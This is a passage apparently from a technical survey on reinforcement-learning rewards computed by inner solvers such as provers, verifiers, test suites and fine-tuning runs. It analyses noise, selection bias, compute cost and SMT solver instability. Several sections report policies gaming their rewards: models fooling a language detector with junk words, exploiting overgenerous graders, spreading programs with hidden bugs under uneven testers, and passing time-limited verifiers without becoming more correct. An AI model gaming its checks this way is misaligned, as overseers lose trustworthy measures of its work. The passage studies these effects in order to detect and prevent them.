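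The size of the rewards helps explain this. The original program reached a loss of 3.255, which would give a reward of 0.307. The best idea that Si and colleagues found by any method reached 3.141, which would give 0.318. Finding that idea added only about 0.011 to the original program's reward, while running without crashing added about 0.3. The share of working programs rose from 63% to 80%, which could account for the whole rise in average reward if every working program had only matched the original. Si and colleagues describe the rise as a fall in average loss from 5.15 to 4.07, but those figures are 1 divided by the average reward, which counts crashes as zero. On the maths task, the final average reward was 0.343, still well below the original program's 0.480.

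The policy's reasoning also became much shorter. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed long reasoning were less likely to run successfully than those that followed short reasoning. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which the executor was more likely to get wrong. Training would then have discouraged complicated ideas whether or not they were good.

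Whether an idea fails depends partly on the executor, the model that implements it. Before any reinforcement learning, Si and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 propose ideas for the maths task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could turn 84% of them into working programs, compared with only 42% for GPT-5. A policy that avoids ideas its executor can't implement is responding to a quirk of the solver, because many of those ideas would get a real score with a better executor.

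The other cause is the objective, which a better executor wouldn't change. REINFORCE and similar methods raise the average reward, but a researcher cares most about the best result. Suppose one idea always earns 0.307, and another earns 0.318 one time in ten and otherwise crashes and earns zero. The second averages about 0.03, so training would eliminate it, even though a researcher who could make ten attempts would probably prefer it. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalizing similar ideas and showing the policy its earlier results, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the first rounds.

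An evolutionary search with the same kind of executor did find better ideas. It kept the ideas that beat the original program and asked a model for new versions of them, along with some entirely new ideas. On the maths task, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student in a graduate course got on the same assignment. On the other task, it cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. The search used much stronger models than the reinforcement learning experiment did, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from keeping the best ideas.

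## Noise in the returned reward

Training the same network design twice with only the random seed changed usually gives slightly different accuracies. Researchers call this difference noise, but they also use the word for errors that every run repeats. Policy-gradient training averages out the differences between runs, but it can amplify the repeated errors.

If $\omega$ stands for the solver's random choices, the gap between the actual reward and a perfect solver's reward $r^\star(x)$ has three parts:

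$$r(x,\omega)=r^\star(x)+\underbrace{b}_{\text{constant bias}}+\underbrace{\beta(x)}_{\text{sample-dependent bias}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon(x,\omega)}_{\text{random variation}}$$

Rerunning the solver on the same sample changes only $\varepsilon$, which averages to zero over many runs. Each part adds its own term to the expected REINFORCE update:

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log P_\theta]=b\,\nabla\sum_x P_\theta(x)=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,\nabla\log P_\theta]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\beta\,\nabla\log P_\theta]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\beta]$$

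The constant bias drops out of the expected gradient because probabilities always sum to 1. Random variation also drops out because it averages to zero for every sample, but it slows learning. If repeated runs on one sample vary as much as true rewards vary between samples, training needs roughly twice as many samples to make an update as precise as it would be without this variation. Only the sample-dependent bias changes the expected gradient, pushing it towards samples whose rewards the solver overestimates.

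If a random tester reuses one fixed list of inputs, the random error from drawing those inputs becomes a sample-dependent bias.

### Choosing the best-scoring sample

Random variation in the reward averages out only if every score enters the update unchanged, but some methods keep only the highest-scoring sample. For example, Zweiger and colleagues trained their policy to imitate the highest-scoring list of study notes for each passage.

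Suppose that five samples are equally good and that each score has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 5 points. The highest of five standard normal draws averages 1.16, so the best sample will look about 5.8 points better than it is. The inflation grows with the number of samples:

| Samples compared | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
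| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same formula to the winner's curse in auctions, multiplying the size of the noise by a factor that grows with the number of candidates. It cites classroom auctions in which the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. When someone chooses among noisy estimates instead of bidding, the effect is called the optimizer's curse, a name that *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler.

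The choice does no harm in this example because the five samples are equally good, but it does harm when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one list of notes has a true score of 50, which the solver measures exactly, and four others have a true score of 48, which it measures with a standard error of 10. At least one of the four will score above 50 about 89% of the time, so the policy will usually imitate a worse list. Selection thus introduces a bias that depends on how noisy each sample's score is, and the policy can gain by writing notes with erratic results. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a rule that avoids some of this bias by subtracting a multiple of each option's standard error before choosing.

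*Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends an independent evaluation of the winning candidate, because the best result seen during a search is probably partly due to luck. The new score is a fair estimate of the winner's value, but it doesn't show whether another candidate was better.

Selection can also happen inside the solver. The solver gap can't be negative when the solver evaluates $f$ exactly. If it has only an unbiased estimate $\hat f$ and returns the lowest value it sees, then

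$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_y \hat f(x,y)\Big]\le\min_y f(x,y)$$

so the returned value can look better than the true optimum. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this optimistic bias from Jensen's inequality. For example, if a judge wrongly reports a failure on 1% of inputs, a search over 100 inputs will reject a flawless program 63% of the time. A longer search makes this worse, whereas with an exact checker it can only make the result more accurate.

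### Noisy estimates in nonlinear rewards

Even without selection, an unbiased estimate can give a biased reward. Suppose the reward is $g(p)$, where $p$ is a success rate that the solver estimates from $M$ independent attempts. For a smooth $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(\hat p)]\approx g(p)+\frac{g''(p)}{2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{M}$$

The extra term disappears if $g$ is a straight line. Otherwise it depends on $p$, and therefore on the sample.

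The learning gain that Macina and colleagues used to reward tutors is nonlinear because it scales up improvements but not declines. If a student solves half of its attempts on average both before and after a useless conversation, and makes 16 attempts each time, the measured gain averages about 0.05 instead of zero. That is roughly a fifth of the gain a competent tutor achieved.

*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) derives how fast such errors shrink for an average over $N$ outer samples, each of which needs its own inner average over $M$ draws. Increasing $N$ alone removes the random error but leaves the bias, so both $N$ and $M$ have to grow. The table gives the mean squared error, the best rate for a total of $T=NM$ draws, and how many times more draws it takes to make the typical error ten times smaller.

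| Outer function | Mean squared error | Best rate | Extra draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $1/N$ | $1/T$ | 100 times |
| Smooth | $1/N+1/M^2$ | $1/T^{2/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Continuous, with kinks | $1/N+1/M$ | $1/T^{1/2}$ | 10,000 times |

The rates for nonlinear functions also require the function not to be too steep. A reward with a jump, such as one that falls to zero when every proof attempt fails, doesn't meet the conditions. Adding another nested average lowers the best rates to $1/T^{1/2}$ for smooth functions and $1/T^{1/3}$ for those with kinks.

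REINFORCE is linear in the reward, so if the reward is an average over solver runs, trainers can run the solver once per sample and use the remaining compute for more samples. If the reward is a nonlinear function of that average, they need several runs per sample, because adding samples doesn't remove the bias caused by too few runs.

### Regret in automatic level design

Automatic level design shows how these errors combine. An agent trained on a few mazes often fails in new ones, so researchers use programs to design new levels throughout training. Each level is a sample, and the level generator is the policy if it is also trained.

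A generator rewarded for making the agent fail can build mazes that nobody could solve, while random mazes are often too simple. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed rewarding the generator for regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score:

$$\text{regret}(x)=U(\pi^\star_x,x)-U(\pi,x)$$

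$U$ is the average score on level $x$, $\pi$ is the agent, and $\pi^\star_x$ is the best way to play that level. Regret is zero for an impossible maze and for one the agent has mastered. But finding $\pi^\star_x$ is an inner problem that nobody can solve exactly for most games.

In PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues train a second agent, the antagonist, to stand in for the best player. The original agent is called the protagonist. Both play each level several times, and the estimate is the antagonist's highest score minus the protagonist's average. The generator and the antagonist train to raise this number, and the protagonist trains to lower it. Dennis and colleagues report that using several runs this way made the reward less noisy.

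In a maze without chance events, using the antagonist's highest score underestimates regret on average. Taking the highest of several scores would normally inflate the estimate, but here one success proves that the maze is solvable, so the highest score can't exceed the best possible one. Suppose a solvable level pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, and both agents succeed with probability $p$ on each of eight runs. The true regret is $1-p$, but the expected estimate is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, the same formula as for Bailey and colleagues' conjecture reward. The underestimate is largest for the hardest levels. When $p$ is 5%, the true regret is 0.95 and the estimate averages 0.29. In a game that involves luck, a fortunate run by the antagonist can also make regret look too high.

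Even exact regret can be the wrong target, which is a specification error. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that chance or hidden information can stop an agent from reaching the best score. If the agent can never get more than 0.7 out of a possible 1, its regret stays at 0.3 even after it has nothing left to learn.

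### Testing the approximations

Many later methods dispense with the antagonist. They generate levels at random, estimate the regret of each, and train the agent on the high scorers. The estimates rely on a value network, which predicts the agent's future score from what it currently observes. Two are common:

- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest score the agent has ever had on the level and subtracts the value network's predictions, averaged over an episode.
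- Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which play went better than predicted, and ignores the times when it went worse.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates in a simulated robot navigation task. They took an agent trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%. They reran the agent on these levels and compared each estimate with learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest for levels the agent solves half the time.

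MaxMC did not correlate with learnability. PVL correlated with it weakly, but varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value network caused these problems, because the robot receives only distance readings from a laser, which aren't enough to judge its situation well.

The lack of correlation between MaxMC and $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, doesn't prove that MaxMC measures regret badly. For solvable levels with only success or failure, exact regret is $1-p$, which is also uncorrelated with $p(1-p)$ when success rates are spread evenly. Stronger evidence against MaxMC is that it rose slightly with the success rate, whereas regret should fall. The test covers one trained agent in one environment.

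Rutherford and colleagues' remedy was to train directly on levels with high learnability, which requires no estimate of the best possible play. By default, their method tries 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest estimates. It outperformed the regret-based methods in four environments. Learnability is a nonlinear function of $p$, so estimating it from $M$ runs does introduce a bias, but a mild one:

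$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p(1-\hat p)]=\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\,p(1-p)$$

The average estimate shrinks by the same proportion for every level, so the averages keep their order. Monette and colleagues extended the score to games with more than two outcomes. They noted that $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, and used the variance of the agent's score instead.

Choosing the top levels still favours estimates that are high by chance. Rutherford and colleagues dealt with the same problem in evaluation by running each agent ten times on each of 10,000 solvable levels, picking out the levels where it did worst, and running it again on those. Without the second run, an agent that solves every level 90% of the time would appear to succeed in only about 58% of attempts on its worst 1% of levels.

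In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) introduced another estimate for levels that are harder than expected. It measures how far the agent's result fell short of the value network's highest prediction during the episode. They warn that if the value network is too optimistic, an unsolvable level can get a high score. They didn't measure how often this happens, but the reasoning is sound, because the maximum of several noisy predictions tends to be too high. To prevent this, they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, which also rejects solvable levels that are still too hard.

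In mazes with a locked door, where the agent may first need to find a key, the new estimate worked much better than MaxMC or PVL, and learnability did poorly. Mead and colleagues also found that MaxMC and PVL, which had been useful for choosing among random levels, performed badly as rewards for a trained generator. This may be because a trained generator, unlike a random one, can learn to produce levels that the estimate overrates. But training a generator is difficult for other reasons too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

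### How much random error training tolerates

Researchers can't compute exact regret in most games, but they can measure how noise affects the training of language models by adding known errors to an accurate checker of programs or maths answers.

Let TPR be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the expected reward is

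$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\text{FPR}+J\,r^\star,\qquad J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

The first term is a constant bias, which training removes, so random errors just multiply the useful signal by $J$. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how this affects GRPO, which scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for answers to the same problem and dividing by the standard deviation. They predict that a model improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model, which started at about 12.8% accuracy, on Python problems with different error rates in the reward.

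| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In their theory, noise with a positive $J$ delays learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. The runs were too short to test this. The theory has an exception for training with a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The final accuracy then depends on $J$, so more training doesn't make up for the noise.

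False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. A possible reason is that, in Rad and colleagues' formulas, learning speed is proportional to $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most programs are wrong, rewards vary far more if wrong ones are accepted than if correct ones are rejected. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the standard deviation is about 0.44 with only false positives and 0.19 with only false negatives, so learning should be 2.3 times faster with only false negatives. Once most programs are correct, false negatives slow learning more, so which type of random error is worse depends on the policy's accuracy.

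How errors are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. When they reversed every test result for all answers to randomly chosen problems, the average final score stayed within 1 point of clean training at error rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These figures are imprecise, and the data are consistent with a true loss of up to 2.9 points at 20%.

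Reversing individual answers did more damage than reversing whole problems. At an error rate of 10%, the best score during training was 86.4% with individual answers reversed and 89.1% with whole problems reversed, compared with 90.0% without errors. Reversing a whole problem exactly reverses its update, so an error rate of $e$ multiplies the expected update by $1-2e$ and keeps its direction. Reversing individual answers has the same effect on expected rewards, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation is nonlinear, so equal expected rewards can produce different updates.

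Tolerance of noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. One model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed, while another collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

### Errors that depend on the answer

When false negatives depend on the answer, the policy can earn more reward by changing its answers, but they still have to be correct. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one checker rejected every answer in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both improved at arithmetic after this initial delay.

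However, real false negatives can do lasting damage. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with an ordinary maths checker finished at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a second model corrected the checker's mistaken rejections.

When a checker's false positives depend on the answer, the policy can earn the reward with wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted answers close to the correct one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving. When they halved the range of accepted errors by allowing errors in only one direction, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, especially for one of the two models. The initial error rate therefore did not reliably predict the outcome.

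Using an exact checker for one step in ten meant that most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it for half the steps. The models usually kept the behaviour that triggered the false positives and learned to combine it with correct answers.

Solver noise that depends on the sample should have similar effects, though none of these experiments used an inner search. A prover's missed proofs are false negatives. Answering in Chinese does no harm in arithmetic, but a policy that poses theorems may have no such way around a prover's weakness in a whole branch of mathematics, and would then abandon that branch. A tester's missed bugs are false positives, and a single value of $J$ can hide how serious they are.

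Suppose that 5% of a policy's programs are correct, 80% have an obvious bug and 15% have a hidden one. An uneven tester passes 10% of the programs with obvious bugs and 90% of those with hidden bugs, while an even tester passes 23% of both. Both testers pass every correct program and the same overall share of wrong ones, so $J$ starts at 0.77 for each. In a simple model of training, the share of each kind of program grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average. By the time training with the even tester produces a policy that writes 90% correct programs, training with the uneven tester has produced one that writes 39% correct programs and 60% with hidden bugs.

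Correct programs would still predominate eventually, because they pass slightly more often. But if the uneven tester also rejects one correct program in five, correct programs receive an average reward of 0.8, while those with hidden bugs receive 0.9. Programs with hidden bugs then predominate, and longer training doesn't prevent this, even though $J$ starts well above zero, at 0.57. $J$ falls to −0.1 as they spread.

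## Compute cost and solver settings

Running a solver longer or more often usually makes a reward more accurate, but the solver has to run on every sample, so the cost multiplies quickly:

$$\text{cost}=T\times N\times c$$

Here $T$ is the number of outer steps (updates to the policy), $N$ is the number of samples per step, and $c$ is the compute the solver uses per sample, including any repeated runs.

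In SEAL, the method that rewards study notes, one outer step is a round with 50 passages and five lists of notes for each, or 250 samples. Each list needs three fine-tuning runs, so a round has 750 inner runs. Zweiger and colleagues report that this takes about six hours on two H100 GPUs. That is 29 seconds per run, close to their general estimate of 30 to 45 seconds for one evaluation, and 86 seconds per sample. The two rounds together cost

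$$2\times 250\times 86\text{ s}\approx 12\text{ hours}$$

Most reinforcement learning runs score far more samples than SEAL does. Tan's first training run called the Dafny verifier about 199,662 times. If each call had taken as long as one of SEAL's inner runs, scoring alone would have taken 67 days.

### What different solvers cost

Scoring a sample with a reward model takes one forward pass through a network. An attack with $K$ gradient steps takes $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a ten-step attack takes as much as about 30 forward passes. An ordinary training update on the same image takes as much as about three, so training against the attack, which requires both, takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. This is close to Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's estimate of up to ten times.

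Proof attempts take compute first to generate and then to check. Generation is slow because the prover writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Isabelle Pool Server* (Ren and Li, 2026) cites a Lean service that checks about 20 proofs per second on 64 processor cores. At that rate, checking the 26,584 attempts that Bailey and colleagues' prover makes on its target problems in each round would take about 22 minutes.

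Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute because it consists of many small steps. SEAL trains on one line of notes at a time and goes through the list ten times, so a list of 20 lines requires 200 weight updates before the quiz.

A faster solver helps only if the solver takes up much of the total time. In *Dockerless* (2026), coding agents spent an average of 2,308 seconds on each attempt at a task, and scoring the attempt added 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the method. Even the slowest method, in which a model explores the code before scoring it, took 7.2% of the total. Ma and colleagues likewise report that verification wasn't the bottleneck in their training, and that a lower time limit doesn't shorten a training step.

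### Ways to save compute

Some ways to reduce compute don't affect the reward. A proof checker has to load its library before checking proofs, and Ren and Li report that the Lean service halved its verification time by reusing processes that had already loaded it. Most other ways to reduce compute change what the solver returns.

Running the solver for fewer steps can change which samples get the highest reward. Suppose the reward is higher when the solver reaches a lower value, as with a learned mask, and the solver starts 2 points above the true optimum on two samples. Sample A has an optimum of 1.0, and each step removes 10% of the remaining gap. Sample B has a worse optimum of 1.2, but each step removes half of the gap. After five steps, the solver returns 2.18 for A and 1.26 for B, and A's value doesn't fall below B's until step 22. Training with a five-step solver would therefore favour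 samples like B, which are quick to solve, just as early stopping in architecture search favoured networks that learn quickly. If the sample is instead rewarded when the search fails, using few steps favours samples that are slow to solve, as one-step attacks did.

A warm start begins the solver from its solution to an earlier sample instead of from scratch. If this halves the initial gap in the example, it saves one step on B and about seven on A. But the returned value then depends on that earlier sample. A new sample can gain by resembling the earlier one if successful searches are rewarded, or by making the old solution useless if failed searches are rewarded. A warm start can also keep the solver in a poor local optimum that a fresh start would have avoided.

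A warm start would make the reward for study notes unreliable. A student model already trained on one list of notes about a passage would do well on the quiz even if the next list were useless. Zweiger and colleagues therefore start each run from the policy's current weights.

A fast test can screen samples before they reach the full solver. If the test takes time $c_1$ per sample and passes a fraction $a$ of samples to a solver that takes time $c_2$, the average time per sample is $c_1+a\,c_2$. With a one-second test that passes 20% of samples to a 30-second solver, the average is 7 seconds. The reward stays the same if the test rejects only samples that the full solver would also reject. For example, running a program on a few stored inputs is a safe first test because a single failure determines the reward.

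Other tests also reject good samples. Bailey and colleagues gave no reward to any proof that used the Lean command "try", because the prover often got stuck in infinite loops with it. This avoids wasting time, but it also denies reward to valid proofs that use the command, so the prover learns to avoid it.

It is usually riskier to let the low-compute test accept samples without running the full solver. In the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, the grader that ignored unnecessary features lowered the true reward in every replication run, significantly in most. The policy exploited a second, differently built overgenerous grader even more.

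An amortized solver, a network trained to predict the solution, saves time overall if there are enough samples. If training takes ten hours and a prediction takes 0.1 seconds instead of the 30 seconds of solving the problem directly, the time saved exceeds the training time after about 1,200 samples.

As long as the trainers evaluate the inner objective exactly at the predicted solution, the returned value still can't be better than the true optimum. If the network instead predicts the optimal value directly, that guarantee no longer holds, and the network is just another reward model. In both cases, the network makes the same error every time it sees the same sample, so the policy can learn to exploit it. The network's predictions may also get worse as the policy's samples become less like those the network trained on. With amortized masks, the network can also encode the answer in its choice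 of pixels, as described earlier. Running a few ordinary solver steps from the predicted solution reduces the error somewhat and takes a modest amount of extra compute.

### When a saving changes which samples win

Reducing compute affects only the noise in the reward if it leaves every sample's expected reward unchanged or shifts them all by the same constant. Testing students on a random half of the quiz questions meets this condition if the reward is their average score. So does running a randomized solver once per sample instead of three times and using the result directly.

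Using fewer inner runs per score can change which samples are selected if the method keeps the best score. With one fine-tuning run per list instead of three, a SEAL round would take about two hours instead of six, but the standard error of each score would be 1.7 times as large. Among five equally good lists, the best score would also overstate that list's quality by 1.7 times as much on average. Lists whose results vary more between runs would win more often.

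Cheong and colleagues also score 750 items per round but divide the work differently. They fine-tune on 15 different outputs per passage, once each, and give every student the quiz three times. Repeating the quiz averages out variation in the answers and the grading, but not in the fine-tuning. For the same number of training runs, their method tries more outputs but scores each one less reliably.

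Fewer steps, warm starts and amortized solvers generally change expected rewards. Trainers can measure how much this matters by running both the faster solver and the full one on a few hundred samples and comparing the rankings. They need to repeat the comparison during training, because a shortcut that is harmless at first may become harmful on later samples.

### How the number of attempts sets the difficulty

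For some rewards, changing a solver setting changes the goal, so the full solver isn't a more accurate version of one that uses less compute. The number of proof attempts in Bailey and colleagues' reward is one such setting.

Suppose a conjecture gets $k$ independent proof attempts, each of which succeeds with probability $p$. Let $S$ be the number of successes. The conjecture earns $1-S/k$, the share of attempts that failed, unless $S=0$, when it earns nothing. Without that exception, the expected reward would be $1-p$, because $S/k$ averages $p$. The exception replaces a reward of 1 with a reward of 0 whenever all $k$ attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$. So

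$$\mathbb{E}[r]=(1-p)-(1-p)^k$$

To find the best success rate, write $q=1-p$ and set the derivative of $q-q^k$ to zero:

$$1-kq^{k-1}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p^\star=1-k^{-1/(k-1)}$$

For $k=8$ this gives 0.26, and for $k=64$ it gives 0.06. The table compares two conjectures with these success rates.

| Attempts $k$ | Best success rate | Expected reward, $p=26\%$ | Expected reward, $p=6\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
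| 4 | 37% | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 26% | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 17% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 11% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The easier conjecture earns about twice as much reward as the harder one with eight attempts, but less with 64. Cutting the number of attempts from 64 to 8 to save compute would therefore also train the conjecturer to pose much easier problems.

Trainers can spend more compute without changing the goal, for example by dividing 64 attempts into eight groups of eight, calculating the reward for each group, and averaging the results. This reduces the noise and leaves the expected reward at $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$. Learnability, $p(1-p)$, also keeps the same goal, because it is highest at a 50% success rate for any number of attempts.

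The derivation leaves out Bailey and colleagues' filter, which gives zero to the easiest 30% of each batch. If a batch is very hard, a conjecture that the prover solves 26% of the time could be among that easiest 30%. The best difficulty therefore depends on the other conjectures in the batch as well as on $k$. The formula also leaves out the quality score.

Settings chosen to save compute can also affect what the policy learns. In the visual puzzle experiment, where the policy chooses how to train a copy of itself, each run took from half a minute to a few minutes. Zweiger and colleagues discarded any choice that needed more than 375 weight updates, so the policy never trained on those choices, even the ones that solved the puzzle. Bailey and colleagues penalized outputs that used more than 80% of the available context. The penalty grew to −1 at the limit, so long proofs lost reward even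 if they were correct.

### Instability in SMT solvers

Renaming a variable or reordering the assumptions can change a reward that depends on an SMT solver, which languages such as Dafny use to search for proofs. These edits don't affect whether a formula is true, but they can turn a quick proof into a timeout. Solvers use heuristics to choose what to try next and often break ties by input order, so a small change can lead to a completely different search.

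Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured solver instability on 60,000 versions of queries (the formulas sent to a solver). The queries came from bounded model checking, which looks for errors in a finite model of a program; symbolic execution, which reasons about many possible runs of a program at once; and an annual solver competition. They shuffled only the order of the assumptions and ran two widely used solvers, Z3 and cvc5, for up to 20 minutes on each version. If every version of a query finished, they called the query unstable when the standard deviation of the times was at least as large as the mean. If some timed out, they called it unstable when the share that finished was clearly between 5% and 95%.

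| Source of queries | Z3, random queries | Z3, hard queries | cvc5, random queries | cvc5, hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| Symbolic execution | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |
| Competition | 5% | 14% | 6% | 12% |

The hard queries were those on which at least one of the solvers had timed out. Among queries whose versions all finished, slower ones also varied more in solving time. The shares also depend on the time limit. Z3 finished about 95% of the versions of the random model-checking queries, but its times still varied by 22% on average, and that variation would matter more under a shorter limit.

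Instability seems to be rarer in some finished projects. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) examined projects that use Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The share of unstable queries ranged from none of 363 in one project to 1.4% of 1,472 in a version of another, and it changed with how many background facts the solver received. But these queries came from proofs that people had already completed, and a policy that is still learning probably produces harder ones.

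### One cause and its repair

One source of instability is how solvers handle statements about all values (quantified statements). Suppose a solver is given that $f(x+1)>f(x)$ for all $x$, that $f(0)>0$ and that $f(3)<0$. To find the contradiction, it has to apply the general rule to 0, 1 and 2. Each application creates a new term that the rule also applies to, so the solver could go on forever. Solvers therefore limit the length of such chains and return "unknown" if they find no proof within the limit.

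In *A Deeper Look at Depth*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) found that the recorded length of a chain could depend on the order of the search. If the solver reached a term by a long route first, the solver might miss a proof that a shorter route would have allowed. They changed Z3 to track the shortest route found, and version 5.0 includes the change.

The test used 55 queries from the unstable core of Mariposa, a benchmark that measures instability. Each query had 100 versions and a 60-second limit.

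| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Versions with the result "unknown" | 489 | 29 |
| Queries with both proved and "unknown" versions | 27 | 4 |
| Versions that timed out | 1,813 | 1,779 |

The number of "unknown" results fell by 94%, but timeouts hardly changed. Almost a third of the 5,500 versions still ran out of time. Most of the failures on this benchmark therefore remain if the reward counts both results as failures. The benchmark consists mainly of queries already known to be unstable, so the improvement on ordinary programs will be smaller.

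### Rewards with a time limit

Training needs some limit, because a single looping proof can occupy a processor indefinitely. Ren and Li list limits from 2 to 300 seconds per call in systems that train or run provers. If $\tau(x)$ is the time the solver needs to verify program $x$ and $L$ is the limit, the reward is

$$r(x)=\mathbb{1}[\tau(x)\le L]$$

where $\tau(x)$ is infinite for a program that can't be verified. Suppose two programs are correct. The solver always verifies the first in 5 seconds, but it needs more than 30 seconds for 40% of the equivalent ways of writing the second. With a 30-second limit, the first earns 1 and the second averages 0.6, so training favours the first.

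Time limits can similarly affect models that write whole proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gave Lean 15 seconds to check each proof during training. If a timeout counts as a failure, a prover trained with such a limit is less likely to learn correct proofs that need heavy computation.

Rerunning the solver on the same text with the same seed usually gives the same result, so instability is mostly a sample-dependent bias, in the terms of the previous section, rather than noise. The policy chooses the names and the order, but it can exploit this bias only if some ways of writing programs are faster across many problems. If the effects are unpredictable from one problem to the next, they act like noise over a large training set. Evans and colleagues suggest that machine learning could find faster ways of arranging queries. If they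 are right, a policy trained with a time limit could learn to do the same.

People already adapt to solvers in this way. In *Sundance*, Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested a new solver on 4,086 queries from Verus projects. Z3 solved 99.8% of them within a minute when it didn't have to produce a checkable proof, and the best of the other solvers solved 95.3%. They point out that Z3 led partly because the projects' developers had used it and would have rewritten anything it couldn't prove. Z3 also has better methods for handling quantifiers.

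The better solver can depend on the time limit. When both solvers had to produce proofs, Sundance solved 75.4% of the queries within one second and Z3 solved 62.1%. Within 60 seconds, Z3 solved 97.7% and Sundance 90.2%.

One remedy is to put every query into a standard form before solving it. In *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2025) sort the assumptions by their structure and then rename the variables in order. Doing this perfectly is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, a problem with no known fast algorithm, so they use an approximation. Across ten shuffled and renamed versions of each query, normalization reduced the variation in solver performance in every category tested, and it added less than 0.8% to the total running time. For one set of Dafny queries, the variation fell by more than three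 quarters, even though the ten versions never became identical.

In a training reward, normalization would reduce how much the policy gains from choosing convenient names. It wouldn't help when the solver is slow on the standard form itself, and programs that need long proofs would still receive lower rewards.

### Which settings to fix, randomize and report

During a run, trainers should not change the settings that define what the policy is supposed to learn, such as the number of proof attempts, the penalty weights, and the student's starting point and training schedule. Changing one of these can raise or lower the reward even if the policy stays the same. The solver version should also stay fixed, since an upgrade to Z3 5.0 would change some verdicts. A limit on the solver's operations is easier to keep consistent than a limit in seconds, because a busy machine does less work per second.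 Z3 and Dafny both offer operation limits.

Settings with no intended meaning are better randomized. Examples are the solver's random seed, the starting point of a search and the inputs that a random tester draws. If these stay fixed, the policy can learn the errors they cause. Drawing new values for each run turns those errors into noise, but doesn't remove any bias that all the values share. For SMT queries, normalizing the query takes less compute than averaging over many random versions of it.

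Ma and colleagues save each result and reuse it when the policy submits an identical program again. This is harmless if the solver always gives the same answer. But if the solver's time limit is set in seconds, a program that happened to time out once would have that result counted against every later copy.

A report of the training run should give the three factors in the cost formula, the number of solver runs per sample, the limits, and the hardware, including how many jobs ran at once. It should also count timeouts separately from rejections. If the pass rate rises mainly because timeouts fall, the policy may have learned to write programs that are easier to verify without writing correct programs more often.

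## How to tell whether the policy learned the property or the solver's quirks

Suppose a verifier has 30 seconds to check each program, and 60% of a policy's programs pass before training and 80% pass after. The developers then rerun the verifier on both sets with ten minutes per program, and 82% of each set passes. The policy has learned to write programs that are quicker to verify, but it writes correct ones about as often as before.

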